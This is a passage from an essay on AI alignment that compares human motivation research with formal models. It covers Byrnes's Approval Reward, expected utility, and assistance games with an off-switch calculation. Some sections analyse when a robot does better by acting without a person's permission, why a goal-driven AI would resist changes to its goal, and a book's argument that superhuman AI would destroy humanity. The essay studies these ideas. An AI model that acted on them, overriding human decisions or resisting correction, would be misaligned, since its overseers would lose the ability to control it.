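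Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees it obeying a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed obeying. A person's brain, however, can reward her for her thoughts as well as her visible behaviour, so she comes to want to have the kinds of desires her friends would admire if they could read her mind. This would explain why people can want sweets and wish they didn't.

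The proposal would also help explain how one species could produce both the Jains, whose religion forbids violence, and the armies of Genghis Khan. People who find approval rewarding would learn gentleness in one society and conquest in the other. But the proposal is still a hypothesis. Byrnes attributes the reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus whose role is conjectural, and he accepts that nobody has worked out all the details. One test would be whether people persist less with distant goals when they can't imagine anyone approving.

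If approval is so important, the argument from human values is less reassuring than it first appears. An AI that learned the same way would acquire whatever the people around it admired. It would also need to care about their approval, and most animals that learn from reward don't care about people's opinions the way people do.

This is part of a wider difficulty in generalising from one species. Billions of people provide a great deal of evidence about what one kind of brain learns in different circumstances, but much less about which features of that brain are necessary for that learning, because nearly everyone has them. A dog has most of the same brain parts as a person, but a dog brought up like a child would still have a dog's values. An AI could differ from people more than a dog does, or less in the ways that matter, and we can't tell which from human evidence alone.

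The human case also gives some reason for pessimism. Pessimists often note that evolution selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who use contraception. Turner thinks this is a bad analogy for training an AI, which he compares instead to what happens within one person's lifetime. But he also thinks that people's values differ from what their reward systems respond to. If a woman cares about her friend and not about her own reward, her friend would consider that a success, but an engineer who wanted her to care about exactly what the reward measured would consider it a failure.

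### Ideals that nobody reaches

Defenders of formal models can accept everything psychologists have found about people, because they see expected utility as an ideal or a limit that agents approach as they become more capable, much as a ball rolls farther on a smoother surface. They would expect people to fall short of that limit, just as they would expect any real ball to stop eventually.

The usual argument for such a limit is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and would pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with X, it would pay to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X. It would then have X again but $3 less. A capable agent would presumably notice the pattern and change its preferences or its behaviour.

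Jessica Taylor, who worked on agents with reflective oracles, argues in *A case for AI alignment being difficult* that some problems can't be solved without considering consequences. Multiplying large numbers doesn't require this, but fixing a sink does, because the test of success is whether the sink works afterwards. Even a mathematician has to consider which lines of thought are likely to be fruitful. Taylor concludes that systems able to solve hard problems over long periods will probably choose actions for their long-term consequences.

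These are reasonable arguments for expecting capable agents to plan and avoid obvious losses, but weaker arguments for expecting them to have a single utility function. As Thornley and Petersen argued, an agent can avoid exploitation even if its preferences have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject expected utility as a standard for AI systems. Since AIXI isn't part of the world it acts in, it is unclear what it would mean for a physical machine to approach it.

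A claim about what agents approach as they become more capable can also become impossible to refute, if every departure from the model is taken to show only that the agent isn't capable enough yet. To make the claim testable, its defender needs to say what should change and how fast. She could predict that more capable agents will make fewer circular choices when they meet new kinds of option. Stronger human players of the four-in-a-row game planned further ahead, which is some evidence of this general kind. But planning further ahead in a game with a fixed goal doesn't show that a person's goals are consistent across their whole life.

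Taylor applies the model to people more directly by assuming that the brain contains one or more approximate maximisers of expected utility, whose goals depend partly on human evolution. She gives avoiding pain as a likely example of such a goal. She presents this as a working assumption, says it may be problematic in some ways, and expects psychology and neuroscience to supply the details. She needs an assumption like this because she defines an AI's alignment by how good its ideal world would be according to human values, so those values must be definite enough to judge a world by.

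Allowing several maximisers makes the assumption much easier to reconcile with the evidence. A person torn between work and a friend might have one maximiser for each. But if there is no limit on their number, a theorist could posit a separate maximiser for every act. The assumption would have content if researchers could identify a part of the brain that pursued the same outcome by new means whenever the old means stopped working. People's planning in the two-step task is a small step towards such evidence, but the task can't show what participants ultimately want, because the researchers chose the prize.

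### Helping someone who makes mistakes

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a formal model of helping, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, a number or list of numbers that represents what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only a prior over its possible values and has to learn θ from what she does.

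In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Counting only her own output, the person does best by making two paperclips, worth 1.04, since one of each is worth 1. But the robot would then infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If she makes one of each and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it makes 50 of each, and the total value is 51. In the best solution, she therefore gives up 0.04 at first to teach the robot what she values.

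This solution requires a person who knows what she wants, wants the same thing throughout, and can work out how the robot will interpret her. In this example, someone who doesn't think of teaching loses only 3.2 points, but mistakes about what is good for her can matter much more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied that problem with a robot that has an off switch. Suppose the robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and lets her decide, and she never makes a mistake, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. In general, with U as the unknown value of the action,

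average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

so a robot that trusts her completely never does worse by waiting.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.5 × e × (−6) = 5 − 8e

If she is wrong more than 37.5 percent of the time, this falls below 2, and the robot does better by acting without her permission. A robot that merely believed she was that unreliable would also act without her permission. A robot that was already certain the action was good would too, because it would have nothing to learn from her.

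Even when people are irrational, a robot that isn't sure what someone wants still has a reason to watch and consult her, as long as her responses carry enough information about her interests and the robot interprets them reasonably well. But there is no longer a guarantee that waiting is never worse, or that the robot will eventually learn θ. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the robot can't work out from behaviour alone how to interpret her mistakes. And if her answers depend on how the robot asks, somebody has to decide which answers should count.

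Turner regards assistance games as another case of theorists choosing a precise formalism too early. He would start by asking what makes people sometimes help one another. That question deserves an answer, but the calculation about the off switch is correct even if no human helper has ever reasoned that way. In that calculation, a machine has a reason to defer to people because it is uncertain about what they want. Someone studying human kindness might not discover that reason.

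### Describing people, advising them and predicting machines

The argument over human values often goes wrong because people use the same formal model for different purposes. A model that describes people has to fit what they do. The choices many people make in the Allais paradox are therefore direct evidence against expected utility theory as a description of people, whatever more capable agents would choose.

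Expected utility can also serve as a standard for how people ought to choose. People's failure to meet the standard doesn't show that it is wrong, just as wrong answers don't discredit arithmetic. Whether people accept the standard once they understand how their choices conflict with it is more relevant. Savage changed his mind about Allais's lotteries, whereas someone who can't rank two careers may think it over and see nothing to correct. Such reactions don't settle whether the standard is right, because people can endorse bad rules. The intractability results also matter here, because it makes little sense to criticise someone for not finishing a calculation that no physical system could complete.

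When theorists use the model to forecast what AI systems will do, the relevance of evidence about people depends on why people depart from the model. Some departures seem to result from limited time and memory. For example, distracted players of the number game held more firmly to their first hypothesis, and a machine with more memory might not. Other departures may result from motives that the model leaves out. More computing power wouldn't remove these departures, and an AI's behaviour would depend on whether it had similar motives.

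Byrnes's 2025 position rests on this distinction. He agrees that the idealised models fail to describe people, and attributes the failure largely to Approval Reward. But he still expects future AI to be ruthless, because he thinks it will lack any such reward. For instance, people are generally content for their goals to change over the years because their friends approve of people who grow and learn. An agent that lacked this motive and wanted only to cure cancer would resist any change to its goal, since the change would make a cure less likely.

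His forecast depends on how developers build the AI. For agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, he expects no Approval Reward unless programmers build it in, which he says they don't yet know how to do. He thinks the standard models of a utility maximiser can't accommodate it. Language models show some of the same behaviour because they imitate people. He declines to judge whether it would last as they became more powerful, because he doesn't expect that kind of system to lead to human-level general intelligence. In a later discussion, Byrnes denied claiming that giving an AI Approval Reward would definitely solve the alignment problem. His argument is therefore conditional, and the experiments on people can support only its claims about people.

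Whether a safe AI would need human-like motives is a separate question. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superhuman AI built with present methods would have alien goals and destroy humanity in pursuing them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a response to the book, accepts that the stranger an AI's motives are, the harder it will be to predict how it will apply them in a new situation. But it treats this concern as separate from the book's central argument. An AI with strange motives might constantly surprise people and still be harmless. Observers who saw an agent spell "paer" guessed that it meant "pear", perhaps because people make that kind of mistake. They might have no such basis for guessing what an unfamiliar kind of mind was trying to do.
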